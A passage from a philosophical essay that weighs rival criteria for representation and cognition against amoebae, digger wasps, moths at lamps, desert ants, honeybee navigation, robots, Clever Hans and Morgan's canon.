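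The comparison shows that a device can represent one thing by responding to another, but not that the bacterium is such a device, since the speedometer has a maker who decided what it was for. De Sá Pereira rejects the reply because there is a simpler account, on which the bacterium just reacts to the magnetic field. Tyler Burge, whose own criterion comes next, has pressed this objection hardest. He argues that once we know what a simple organism is sensitive to and how that sensitivity helps it survive, we learn nothing more by calling its states accurate or inaccurate. If that sensitivity is enough for the states of bacteria and amoebae to count as representations, the label becomes trivial.

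In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga defends the label. One of his examples is AN2, a nerve cell in crickets that fires at the ultrasound of a hunting bat and makes the cricket steer away. The ultrasound is what Dretske called a triggering cause, because it explains why the cell fires at that moment. It does not explain why the firing makes the cricket turn away rather than do something else or nothing. Explaining that requires what Dretske called a structuring cause, which here is that the cell's firing coincided with the presence of bats in the cricket's evolutionary past. Artiga concludes that what the state represents does help explain behaviour, because it explains why crickets have this connection between the cell's firing and turning away.

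A wiring diagram of the cricket would indeed leave that out. But we could give the same explanation without the word "represents", by saying that the cell's firing correlated with bats and that crickets left more offspring if they turned away when it fired. Burge can therefore accept that evolutionary history explains something, as Artiga has shown, and still deny that the explanation needs the word.

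If an evolved function is enough, the amoeba's chemical receptors probably qualify, which makes step 2 of the argument doubtful. But Dretske himself held that a state's content explains behaviour only when learning has connected the state to the behaviour, which rules out inborn states like these. He argued that natural selection explains why a trait is common in a population but not why a particular individual has it, just as Clyde's preference for redheads does not explain why his girlfriend Doris has red hair. Artiga replies that philosophers have largely abandoned this view of natural selection.

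If Dretske was right, an amoeba's inborn attraction to a peptide involves no cognitive state in the sense used here, because whatever its receptors represent does not help explain why it crawls toward the peptide. An amoeba that had really learned to associate the anode with food would be a better candidate. The missing controls in the conditioning experiments therefore matter more on Dretske's view than on the others.

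### Seeing the same size at different distances

Burge set out a stricter criterion in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He separates perception from sensory registration, in which an inner state reliably varies with a stimulus, and may serve a biological function, without representing anything. A state counts as a perception only if we have to mention its accuracy or inaccuracy to explain it. He argues that the mark of such states is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent something as the same even when the sensory stimulation it causes changes greatly.

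Size constancy is a good example. A cup 10 centimetres wide takes up an angle of about 5.7 degrees at the eye when it is 1 metre away, and about 2.9 degrees when it is 2 metres away. Its image on the retina halves in width, yet we see a cup of the same size. The angle cannot tell us the size by itself, because a bowl 20 centimetres wide at 2 metres also takes up 5.7 degrees. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem: many different scenes would produce the same pattern of light on the retina. To recover the size, the visual system must combine the angle with some estimate of distance. The geometry is

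width = 2 × distance × tan(angle / 2).

The eyes turn inwards more for near things, which is one clue to distance. If they are 6 centimetres apart, their lines of sight meet at about 3.4 degrees when they fix on something 1 metre away and at about 1.7 degrees when it is 2 metres away. With the right distance, both views of the cup give 10 centimetres.

Suppose the system wrongly takes the farther cup to be 1 metre away. From the 2.9 degrees it will arrive at a width of 5 centimetres. The retina has registered the light correctly, and every cell may have worked as usual, but the resulting width is wrong. Calling this an error seems to add something, as it did not with the candle under the thermostat. We are explaining how a system arrives at an object's size from evidence that does not settle it, and the explanation covers both its correct and incorrect results.

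Burge adopts the criterion because vision science has explained a great deal in this way, in a tradition that Hermann von Helmholtz began in the nineteenth century. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses how little intellect he requires. The processes are automatic and unconscious, and the perceiver needs no knowledge of geometry or concept of size.

Burge still excludes the amoeba. He accepts that its sensitivity to light is anatomically and physiologically continuous with human vision, but he thinks that explanations of vision reveal a kind of state that the amoeba lacks. According to Sims, Burge suggests tentatively that perception extends as far as arachnids. But Ganson, Bronner and Kerr explain in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content* that even human smell is only registration by Burge's standard, not perception, since it records the chemicals at the nostrils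 and has no underdetermination problem to solve.

Burge also argues that Dretske was wrong to settle for biological function, because a sensory system can perform its function well while being wrong most of the time. Suppose that running from a fox uses 1 unit of a rabbit's energy, and that failing to run from a real fox does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 units. On average, the rabbit then does better by running whenever the chance of a fox is above 1 in 1,000. An alarm that is false 99 times in 100 would serve the rabbit very well, so serving the rabbit well cannot be the same as being accurate.

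De Sá Pereira accepts this for some cases but thinks that Burge separates accuracy from usefulness too sharply. A tiger stalking a deer must track the deer's position, distance and movement through changing light and cover. The tiger catches its prey only about once in five attempts, but it would hardly ever succeed if it did not see the deer accurately. Natural selection can therefore favour accuracy itself. De Sá Pereira proposes keeping Dretske's functions for animals with perceptual constancy and giving up the claim that bacteria represent. This compromise is attractive, though it excludes the amoeba.

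The most serious objection to Burge is that he has not established a distinction between perception and mere sensation. Adams and Maher describe a constancy mechanism as one that produces the same type of response to many different stimulations, so that the response tracks a single feature of the surroundings. But sensory registration also tracks features of the surroundings. Adams and Maher argue that if a simple correlation with the environment is not representation, a correlation maintained by a more elaborate mechanism should not be either.

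Some constancies may not require the system to go beyond the stimulus. When the light in a room changes, the signals that two coloured surfaces produce in the eye both change, but the ratio between them stays nearly the same. A visual system could keep colours stable by responding to that ratio, which is already present in the stimulus.

Burge recognises constancies that are not perceptual. Gross, in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*, gives Burge's example of salmon returning to their breeding grounds. As a salmon swims, its head swings from side to side, sampling the water for chemical traces, and the fish turns towards the stronger concentration. It keeps its heading although the water around it varies. But the sampling and its connection to the muscles can explain this, so Burge sees no need for a representation of the breeding grounds. A similar point applies to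 the amoeba in the activator and inhibitor model, which heads towards the source of a chemical whether the overall concentration is high or low.

So constancy alone cannot separate the cup from the salmon. Burge answers that a constancy counts as perceptual only if its mechanism works on representations. Gross points out that perceptual constancies are then trivially sufficient for perception, and that Burge does not offer constancy as a test for disputed cases. Ganson and colleagues dispute the claim that constancy is also necessary for perception. We see distance partly by comparing the slightly different images in our two eyes, and they argue that this is not a constancy mechanism in the psychologists' sense, although Burge speaks of "distance constancy".

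The remaining question is whether an explanation needs accuracy and error. Burge's case is strongest where one rule predicts both. Ganson and colleagues mention a theory of how we see shades of grey, on which the visual system treats the brightest surface in view as white. This usually gives the right result, but the theory also correctly predicts that a dark grey sheet, alone in a spotlight in a dark room, will look white. We have no comparable theory of an amoeba's mistakes, so Burge can tell the clear cases apart. Where a simple theory of mistakes is available but a theory without representation works almost as well, we can't apply his criterion until we decide which explanation is better.

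### Recognising a crumpled shirt

Jerry Fodor approached the question by considering what an organism responds to. He believed that beliefs and desires are real inner representations, and opponents objected that he had no principled way to limit which things have them. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, reports that Fodor took this objection seriously, because without a limit we would have no good reason to deny that paper clips have representations. Fodor tried to set a limit in his 1986 paper "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations".

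Fodor called a property nomic if it figures in laws of nature, as wavelength and chemical concentration do. Being a crumpled shirt is not nomic, since no law of physics, chemistry or biology is about crumpled shirts, which may be of any colour and almost any shape. Yet people recognise them reliably. No law can connect the property of being a crumpled shirt directly to what a person does, so Fodor thought that something inside the person had to make the connection. The person detects nomic properties such as edges and brightness, infers from them that the thing is a crumpled shirt, and acts on that conclusion. The state of taking it to be a crumpled shirt is a representation. When *Paramecium* backs away from a harmful chemical, a law can link the chemical to the movement, so explaining the movement doesn't require a representation.

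By Fodor's criterion, the amoeba has no representations. It might pass if it responded to food as such, because "food" is about as unlikely to appear in a law of nature as "crumpled shirt", but there is no sign that it does. It responds to particular molecules and will crawl towards a peptide even when it doesn't lead to food.

Critics charge that the test is circular. On Fodor's own account, people recognise crumpled shirts by detecting nomic properties. So whenever someone responds to a crumpled shirt, we should be able to explain her behaviour by citing only the nomic properties of the light reaching her eyes and their effects inside her, without saying that she is responding to the property of being a crumpled shirt. If we did say so, it would be because we already believed that she represented the thing as a shirt, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

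Artiga mentions that fire ants carry dead members of the colony out of the nest when they detect certain chemicals. This behaviour looks like a response to a non-nomic property, and so meets the criterion, if we describe it as a response to dead nestmates, but not if we describe it as a response to chemicals. To choose between these descriptions, we seem to need to know already what goes on inside the ant.

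A defender of Fodor could reply that we can choose by experiment. We could put the chemicals on a bead or a living ant, and remove them from a dead one. If the ants carry out whatever has the chemicals on it, a short list of nomic properties predicts what they do, and we need not mention death. No short list would work for people and shirts, because we would have to keep adding patterns of light indefinitely, and all they would have in common is that a crumpled shirt can produce them. This is close to Bennett's point that "It is looking for food" unites episodes that physiology leaves separate.

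The reply makes the test usable without first looking inside the organism. But whether a list is short is a matter of degree, so the test no longer sharply separates creatures with representations from those without them. The lack of a short list also does not prove that there is a representation rather than a very complicated causal sensitivity. Silvers concludes that counterexamples leave Fodor's arguments for the distinction inconclusive.

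### Thinking about it in one way and not another

Fred Adams, who is not the Adams of Adams and Maher, set the strictest requirement in a 2018 attack on the biogenic approach. He requires states with conceptual content, which he illustrates with a warming room. When air gets warmer, the average kinetic energy of its molecules increases. A woman who senses that the room is getting warmer therefore also senses that this energy is increasing, whether she knows it or not. But she can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Her sensory state carries information about both because they are the same thing, while her thought represents it only as warming.

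Adams takes this difference to separate meaning from mere information, and he thinks cognition requires meaning. Sensory states may carry information and even be representations, but without concepts they produce only hardwired responses that suit the circumstances. Bacteria and plants, he says, have no inner states that are true or false of things outside them, and he thinks researchers who attribute cognition to them are talking about something else. He also denies cognition to the amoeba, because nothing in its behaviour suggests that it can think of food in one way rather than another. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, describes a related reason for doubt, the view that cognition requires computation over representations whose content does not come from an interpreter.

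Adams appeals to what cognitive scientists mean by "cognition". Sims replies that much of cognitive science concerns processes that need no concepts. For example, a baseball fielder can catch a fly ball by running so that the ball stays steady in his field of view, without working out where it will land or thinking about its path. Cognitive scientists have studied this and many other links between seeing and moving for decades.

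Adams could respond that a good deal of what cognitive science studies is not cognition. But then, as Sims points out, he needs an independent way to pick out the part that is. If he selects the studies that involve concepts, and then cites them to show that cognition involves concepts, he has argued in a circle.

The warm room example still shows that having a thought about temperature is different from having a body that reacts to it, and that a creature capable of such a thought has an ability the amoeba lacks. But it does not establish that everything below that ability is non-cognitive. Burge would object that drawing the line there makes perception far too intellectual, since on his account an animal without concepts can see a thing's size and can also misperceive it.

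### How the choice affects the argument

Applied to the same three cases, the criteria give these results.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Amoeba crawling towards food | Person seeing the cup keep its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biogenic: processing that keeps an organism going | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dretske: a function of indicating | Only a function that its makers gave it | Yes if evolved functions are enough, no if learning is necessary | Yes, with the same proviso |
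| Burge: perceptual constancy | No | No | Yes |
| Fodor: response to non-nomic properties | No | No | Not for seeing its size, yes for recognising a cup |
| Fred Adams: concepts | No | No | Only if she also has a thought about it |

For the amoeba, step 2 is true by the last three criteria, false by the biogenic one, and disputed among people who accept Dretske's starting point. Learning more about the amoeba's chemistry could change some of these answers, but it could not settle which criterion in the table to use. Burge, for example, would have to reconsider his answer if the steps that biologists have not yet traced turned out to involve something like computing size from angle and distance.

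Burge's criterion also makes parsimony less important than the five-step argument suggests. Burge allows a representation only where the explanation needs one. If chemistry explains the amoeba's crawling without any mention of accuracy, his criterion already implies that no representation is involved, and the appeal to parsimony in step 3 adds nothing. Using the criterion to deny that the amoeba has representations, and then adding that this is also the simpler explanation, counts one consideration twice. Artiga would not accept the criterion, so an argument against him still has to defend the appeal to explanatory need.

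The philosopher David Papineau analyses representation in terms of beliefs and desires. He thinks it is a moot point whether to speak of representation in simple systems that lack the special features of that psychology. If he is right, two biologists could know every relevant fact about the amoeba and disagree about whether it represents food, without either being mistaken about the amoeba.

The choice of words would then matter little in the easy case, but it matters more at step 5, where the argument moves from amoebae to any system whose behaviour a process without cognition can explain. Fred Adams's criterion makes it easy to deny that an amoeba has cognition, but it also implies that the fielder's running and the way we see the cup aren't cognitive, and anyone who relies on it for the amoeba has to accept those results. Someone who requires an amoeba to have concepts, but a human being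 to have only constancy, has assumed the difference between them that the argument was supposed to show.

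## How much insect behaviour can simple mechanisms explain?

Step 2 of the argument is the claim that a process without cognition is enough. This is easy to believe of an amoeba, which does very little, but harder to defend for insects, which do much more. A honeybee has about a million nerve cells, and it can find flowers a kilometre or more from its hive, fly back and show other bees the way. For insects, we have to check the claim one behaviour at a time.

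### The wasp at her burrow

The standard example of a mindless insect is a digger wasp. A female *Sphex* uses her sting to paralyse a cricket, without killing it, so that she can store it in her burrow as food for her young. She drags the cricket to the entrance, leaves it there, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls it in. She seems to be checking that all is well inside. But if someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times in a row, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

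Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is only a mechanical routine. Two rules would be enough to produce the wasp's behaviour. The first is to go in after bringing prey to the entrance. The second is to pull the prey in if it is still there on coming out, and otherwise to bring it back to the entrance. A wasp that could only follow these rules would repeat the routine for as long as the experimenter kept moving the prey.

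In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did play the trick forty times on one wasp, and the others he tried in her colony were just as persistent. But he also described a second colony of the same species, where a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in after two or three repeats. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in a different place, the trick worked every time. Fabre concluded that the quicker wasps were a minority, without explaining why.

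The exceptions disappeared in the retelling. Wooldridge's references include *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which has a paragraph on Fabre's forty repeats. The same paragraph goes on to describe an American wasp, studied by George and Elizabeth Peckham, that did drag her prey straight in after several repeats. Wooldridge told only the first half. Keijzer also collected the later results:

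| Observer | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea*, on three days | She broke the routine each day, after about four repeats on two days and seven on the last |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei*, which hunts caterpillars | Up to 20 repeats, then they broke the routine |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four repeats |
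| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the routine, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

These results refute the claim that digger wasps can only follow the two rules, but they don't show that anything cognitive gets a wasp out of the loop. Habituation, which single cells also show, could be enough. Suppose that her inclination to go in alone starts at 1, falls by a fifth with each visit, and no longer produces a visit once it is below 0.4. After four visits it is about 0.41, and after five it is about 0.33. So she goes in once as usual and repeats the visit four times before pulling the prey in, as the Peckhams' wasp did on the first day. If the inclination fell by only 2% with each visit, she would go in 46 times, and Fabre would have given up before she stopped.

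Repeating the same routine is also poor evidence that a wasp has no understanding of what she is doing. A pilot may restart a checklist after every interruption, and after forty interruptions she could look mechanical too. The wasp's visits to the burrow may also be useful. Walter Teschner found that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab their prey. Jane Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the entrance.

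Some digger wasp behaviour goes well beyond the two rules. One of Teschner's wasps had a burrow on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough as she turned round at the entrance. The seventh time, she took hold of it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. Habituation could explain why she stopped using her old method but not why she tried the new one, although a single observation can't rule out luck. Gerard Baerends found that *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once. On one visit she inspects the larva and its remaining food, and what she finds affects how many caterpillars she brings later that day and even the next, so she needs a lasting record of each nest.

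Keijzer suggests that the simpler story survived partly because it suited both Fabre, who wanted to separate instinct from the human mind, and Wooldridge and Dennett, who wanted to show that minds could be mechanisms. He also suggests that people stop seeing something as an agent once somebody else controls it completely. If he is right, the story is persuasive partly because people see the experimenter control the wasp. But reliably triggering a response shows only that the wasp is causally sensitive, which nobody doubted.

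### Insects round a lamp

A simple mechanism does much better at explaining why moths and other insects circle lamps. People have proposed that insects navigate by the lamp as if it were the moon, that they head for it as they would for a gap in the leaves, that its heat attracts them, or that it blinds them. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed insects in three dimensions and found that most of them did not behave as any of these explanations predicts.

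Most flying insects tend to keep their backs towards the brightest part of their surroundings, a reaction called the dorsal light response. Throughout the history of insect flight the brightest part has been the sky, even at night, so the response helps to keep an insect the right way up. Near a lamp, it tilts the insect sideways. The force from an insect's wings acts in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body, so an insect that tilts also turns, like an aeroplane banking. For a level turn,

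radius = speed² / (g × tan(bank angle)),

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. In the laboratory, common darter dragonflies typically banked by about 12 degrees under light from the ceiling and 44 degrees near a lamp. At an assumed speed of 2 metres a second, 12 degrees gives a turn with a radius of about 1.9 metres, and 44 degrees gives one of about 0.4 metres. An insect that keeps its back to the lamp keeps turning towards it, and so goes round and round.

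The same response explains two other behaviours in the 477 field recordings. An insect flying away from the lamp tilts its back towards the light behind it, climbs steeply and loses speed. An insect flying over the lamp turns upside down and dives.

Fabian and colleagues also tested cases where the theories make different predictions. An insect that steers by the moon has to keep it on the same side, so an insect that mistook a lamp for the moon should keep the lamp on the same side too. But when the researchers switched off one lamp and lit another nearby, 25 of the 37 insects that moved to the new lamp started circling in the opposite direction, with the light on their other side. When the researchers shone ultraviolet light onto a white sheet on the ground, insects above it flipped over and crashed. Insects flew normally beneath a lit sheet overhead, which resembles the sky.

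In computer simulations, simulated insects that tilted their backs towards a lamp stayed near it, while those that did not tilt drifted away at almost 2 metres a second. This shows that tilting is enough to trap an insect. The experiments with real insects make it likely that tilting is also the actual cause, and they support that conclusion whether or not one prefers simple explanations.

The explanation does not account for the oleander hawkmoths and vinegar flies, which flew over the lamps undisturbed. Nobody yet knows why they did, even though lamps in the field do trap those hawkmoths. Fabian and colleagues did not test what happens at longer range, but they mention an earlier experiment in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at it. Lamps may therefore mostly catch insects that happen to be passing.

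We can now explain why moths circle a lamp without supposing that they want to reach it. This doesn't settle whether they misrepresent the lamp as the sky. A similar question arises about the bacterium and the bar magnet.

### The ant's home vector

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* looks for food on a winding path that can take it more than 100 metres from its nest. When it finds some, it runs home in a straight line. It does this by path integration, keeping a running total of how far it has gone in each direction and using the total to work out the way back. It judges direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

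Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested whether the ants measure distance by something like counting steps. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from their nest to a feeder. They caught ants at the feeder and either glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts or cut their legs short. They then put each ant into a longer channel and noted where it stopped running and began pacing back and forth in search of the nest. Ants with normal legs searched around 10.2 metres from the start, ants on stilts around 15.3 metres, and ants on the shortest stumps around 5.75 metres.

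These ants had walked out on normal legs and back on altered ones. When the same ants later made the whole trip on altered legs, those on stilts searched around 10.55 metres and those on stumps around 10.25. So the operation had not spoiled their ability to measure distance. They misjudged it only when their strides back differed in length from their strides out.

Stride length accounts for nearly two thirds of each group's error. Judging by video of their gait, the ants on stilts should have gone about 32% too far and those on stumps should have stopped about 28% short. The actual errors were 50% and 44%. The sight of the ground moving past at a different rate might account for some of the rest, though earlier experiments suggest that it has little effect on these ants.

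Suppose an ant keeping this running total walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north. The nest is now 3 metres west and 4 metres south, a straight run of √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. This distance and direction are the ant's home vector. If somebody picks the ant up and puts it down 2 metres further east, it still runs the same distance in the same direction. It ends its run 2 metres east of the nest and starts searching there. Its error equals the displacement, whatever route it took on the way out.

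The ant seems to have a representation of where the nest is, which was accurate until somebody moved the ant. The nest is out of sight, and something in the ant stands in for it. One rule, the addition of distances and directions, predicts both the successful run home and the errors after displacement or a change in leg length. Describing the ant's state as accurate or inaccurate therefore explains more than it did with the thermostat and the candle.

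A sceptic can reply that the running total only registers the ant's own walking. It did so correctly even after the displacement, since the ant had walked 3 metres east and 4 metres north. The total then makes the ant run a certain distance in a certain direction. *Animal navigation without mental representation* classes path integration as a skill, along with walking towards a visible tree and following a remembered series of turns, and points out that we can follow a familiar route while thinking about something else. On this view, the home vector is one more link in a causal chain.

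But a causal link can also be a representation, so the sceptic has to show that we lose nothing by describing the home vector only as a record of walking. We do seem to lose something, because the ant starts searching when the vector reaches zero, and that makes sense only if the vector represents where the nest should be. The sceptic could describe this in causal terms too, by saying that natural selection favoured ants that searched at that point. Even so, the home vector is a much better candidate for a representation than anything found in an amoeba. Anyone who thinks representation requires concepts will reject it, since nothing here suggests that the ant can think about its nest.

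### Do honeybees have a map?

A map would be more useful than a home vector, which leads to only one place. Researchers have argued about which animals have a "cognitive map" since the psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term in 1948. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators agree that a map must at least represent several locations in a single coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two points.

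Path integration alone can produce some novel shortcuts, which researchers usually took as the decisive sign of a map. Suppose that an ant knows one feeder 3 metres east and 4 metres north of its nest, and another 6 metres due east. It reaches the first feeder, finds it empty and switches to its memory of the second. Its running total is now 3 metres east and 4 metres north, and it has to walk until the total is 6 metres east. It therefore heads straight for the second feeder, 3 metres east and 4 metres south of the first, along a line it has never taken. The ant does this by comparing its running total with the second feeder's stored vector, without ever comparing the two stored vectors with each other.

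In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) described a computer model that takes shortcuts by path integration, without a map. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* later reported that real ants take such shortcuts between known feeding places, in channels that hide every landmark. A shortcut is therefore evidence of a map only if path integration could not have produced it.

The evidence from honeybees is harder to explain this way. Randolf Menzel and his colleagues trained bees to fly to a feeder several hundred metres from the hive, caught them as they were about to leave it, and carried them in a dark box to another part of the area they had explored. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes how the researchers then released the bees and tracked them by radar. Suppose the feeder was 400 metres east of the hive and the researchers carried a bee 300 metres north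 from there. The bee would first fly 400 metres west, as if nobody had moved it, and end up 300 metres north of the hive. It would then search in loops before setting off in a straight line. Most bees flew directly to the hive, but some flew to the feeder first and then home. They could see neither the hive nor the feeder from where they began these straight flights. Menzel's group concluded that the bees had worked out their position on a mental map.

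Cruse and Wehner tried to reproduce the homing of displaced bees without a cognitive map. Their simulated bee has a path integrator and a set of separate memories, each of which links a landmark to a direction of flight. Which memories are active depends on whether the bee is heading out or heading home. The bee can't combine the memories to calculate anything new. After being displaced, it flies its home vector and then searches until it comes across a familiar landmark. It then follows the direction linked to that landmark, which takes it to the hive or to another landmark.

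The bees that went to the feeder first are harder for the model to explain. Cruse and Wehner suggest that these bees alternated between the settings for heading out and heading home. The outbound setting engaged the path integrator, and the homebound setting engaged a landmark that pointed home. But the path integrator does not register the ride in the box, so in the example it would lead the bee back to the release point, 300 metres north of the real feeder. The bee would reach the feeder only if the pull to the east and the landmark's pull to the south happened to combine in about the right proportion. Cruse and Wehner also mention a simpler possibility, that the bee had come across a landmark it associated with flying out to the feeder. They leave open why these bees were set to head out.

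So the model reproduces the flights straight home fairly naturally and the flights to the feeder with some help. It doesn't simulate learning, because Cruse and Wehner supplied the landmark memories themselves. They had said in advance that a definite solution like this would let them give up the map as the more complex hypothesis, and that failing to find one would make a map more probable. This is a fair way to use the model, though its success depends on whether real bees have the memories the model needs.

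Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, defends the map partly with bees that his group had anaesthetised before moving them. Because the sun moves, a bee has to know the time to use it as a compass, and anaesthesia stops the bee's internal clock. If the sun moves 60 degrees while the clock is stopped, a bee that has learned to fly south from a certain landmark should fly 60 degrees off course. The anaesthetised bees got home anyway, so they can't simply have followed a stored compass direction. Allen Cheung and other critics of the experiment argued in 2014 that the bees might have taken their direction from the landscape, such as the familiar shape of the skyline, which would not require a map either.

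Other experiments are consistent with both a map and a simpler mechanism. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* reports that bees caught leaving the hive and forced to take a detour through a tunnel still showed a flight vector towards the food. A stored vector would be enough to explain this. *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers* showed that a simple procedure without a map could reproduce the routes that bumblebees develop between feeding places. It also reported that the bees kept visiting a place after researchers had removed its flower. But people with good mental maps also sometimes drive to their old office by mistake, so this habit doesn't rule out a map.

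Bumblebees may have something between a single running total and a common coordinate system. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to get home. According to *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, a map would also require a bee to recall its position from a familiar view, and the view from a position. The model in that paper does neither and still navigates successfully, though the bumblebees seem capable of something like the first.

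Both sides claim that their explanation is simpler. Cruse and Wehner call the map more complex because it requires an ability to combine memories, which separate memories do not require. *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* concedes that its experiments cannot distinguish a map from a homing vector stored for each familiar place, but still proposes the map as parsimonious. A map requires a more powerful kind of computation than separate vectors do, but leaves the bee fewer separate things to learn. The experiments have not yet settled whether bees have a map or separate vectors, and an appeal to simplicity will not settle it while the two sides measure simplicity differently.

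Even if Cruse and Wehner are right, the bee is not a clear example for step 2. Their model has no map, but it includes stored vectors, remembered landmarks and a record of the bee's current position. If the ant's home vector is a representation, these probably are too. The dispute is therefore mostly about what kind of inner states bees have, rather than whether they have any.

### What a robot can show

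Cruse and Wehner tested their idea in a computer simulation, which contains only what the programmer puts in. Other researchers have built robots, which have to cope with slipping wheels and background noise. In the late 1980s, Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built Genghis, a small six-legged robot. Separate simple controllers moved its legs and reacted to obstacles, and their interactions let it walk over rough ground. Another layer of controllers let it follow people by their warmth. Genghis had no map of the ground and no central plan. Brooks argued that a robot can often do without an internal model of the world, because it can use its sensors to check the world itself.

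In the 1990s, Barbara Webb built a wheeled robot to test one explanation of how a female cricket finds a singing male. Sound reaches a cricket's eardrums from inside as well as outside, through a tube that connects its ears. At the pitch of the male's song, this makes the female's response stronger on the side nearer to him. Webb's robot imitated this effect electronically and turned towards whichever side reached a threshold first. It reacted to the start of each sound, so a song with the wrong rhythm failed to guide it. The robot found its way to a loudspeaker playing cricket song, although it had no separate mechanism for recognising the song.

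A robot like this is a good answer to the claim that a cricket must recognise the song before she can approach it, because it shows that the behaviour is possible without a separate step of recognition. But real crickets may still recognise the song first. Similarly, if I build a pendulum clock that always agrees with my neighbour's clock, I have shown that a pendulum could be driving hers, but hers may contain a quartz crystal. Robots that use maps can also find their way about, and *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* describes such robots as a way to explain how brains build maps. A successful robot without a map therefore can't prove that bees have no map, because by the same reasoning a successful robot with a map would prove that they have one.

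A robot is most useful when it fails in conditions where a different mechanism would succeed, because this suggests a test. Researchers still have to put the insect in the same conditions. In the same way, I could find out whether my neighbour's clock is pendulum or quartz without opening it by carrying it up a high mountain, where gravity is weaker. A pendulum clock would lose about half a minute a day there, and a quartz clock would not. A robot that counted the turns of its wheels could have found its way home as accurately as a desert ant, but researchers had to put real ants on stilts to show that they rely on their strides.

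## Does Morgan's canon justify leaving cognitive states out?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. Von Osten believed he had taught the horse to calculate, and a committee that watched Hans perform in 1904 found no trickery. Hans could even answer strangers when von Osten was not there.

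The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under different conditions. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer but rarely when the questioner did not, and he did badly when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number. They were unaware of both movements. Hans began tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when they raised their heads, and Pfungst could start and stop him by making these movements on purpose.

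Clever Hans became the standard warning against crediting animals with too much, and his story makes Morgan's canon attractive. Anyone who followed the canon in 1904 would not have credited Hans with arithmetic while a less sophisticated ability could explain his behaviour, and would have been right. Pfungst went further and found conditions in which a horse that could calculate would behave differently from one that watched people. His results also showed that Hans had learned to notice movements that a committee of experts had missed, a considerable ability that looks like perception even though it isn't arithmetic.

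### What Morgan wrote

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published his canon in 1894, ten years before the inquiry into Hans. He wrote that we may "in no case" interpret an action as the work of a "higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the work of one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". According to *Simple minds* (Heyes, 2012), Morgan's scale had instinct at the bottom, intelligence guided by associative learning in the middle, and reason at the top. Morgan was worried about stories of clever pets. He had seen his own dog first lift a gate latch with its head by accident and only gradually make a habit of it, but someone who saw only the dog lifting the latch and walking out might think it understood latches.

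Morgan added two qualifications. The first, also from 1894, is that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought the simplest way to explain a dog's behaviour was often to assume that the dog thinks as we do, because we already know how we would open a gate ourselves. He meant the canon to guard against such explanations, so it is odd that many people now treat it as a rule in favour of simple ones.

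*Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* reproduces the second qualification, from the 1903 edition of Morgan's book. Morgan wrote that the canon "by no means excludes" explaining an activity by higher processes if we already have "independent evidence" that the animal has them. If other experiments had shown that a dog could reason about mechanisms, the canon would allow us to explain its escape through the gate by reasoning, even though trial and error might also account for it. How the canon applies to a piece of behaviour therefore depends on what else we know about the animal.

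Morgan was also willing to be impressed by animals. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, reports that he marvelled at a digger wasp that pounded down the earth over her burrow with a pebble held in her jaws.

Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, sorts later psychologists' interpretations of the canon into four. The strictest, held by some behaviourists in the early twentieth century, bans explaining animal behaviour by mental states of any kind. Fitzpatrick replies that calling all such explanations anthropomorphic assumes that only humans have mental states, which is the point in dispute. The mildest is a reminder to students not to repeat the mistake people made about Hans. The other two fall between these extremes. Under a "conservative" canon, we accept the lowest explanation that fits the data, while under a "restraining" canon, we only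 refuse to accept a higher explanation while a lower one fits. The argument about the amoeba depends heavily on the difference between these two.

### An argument from probability

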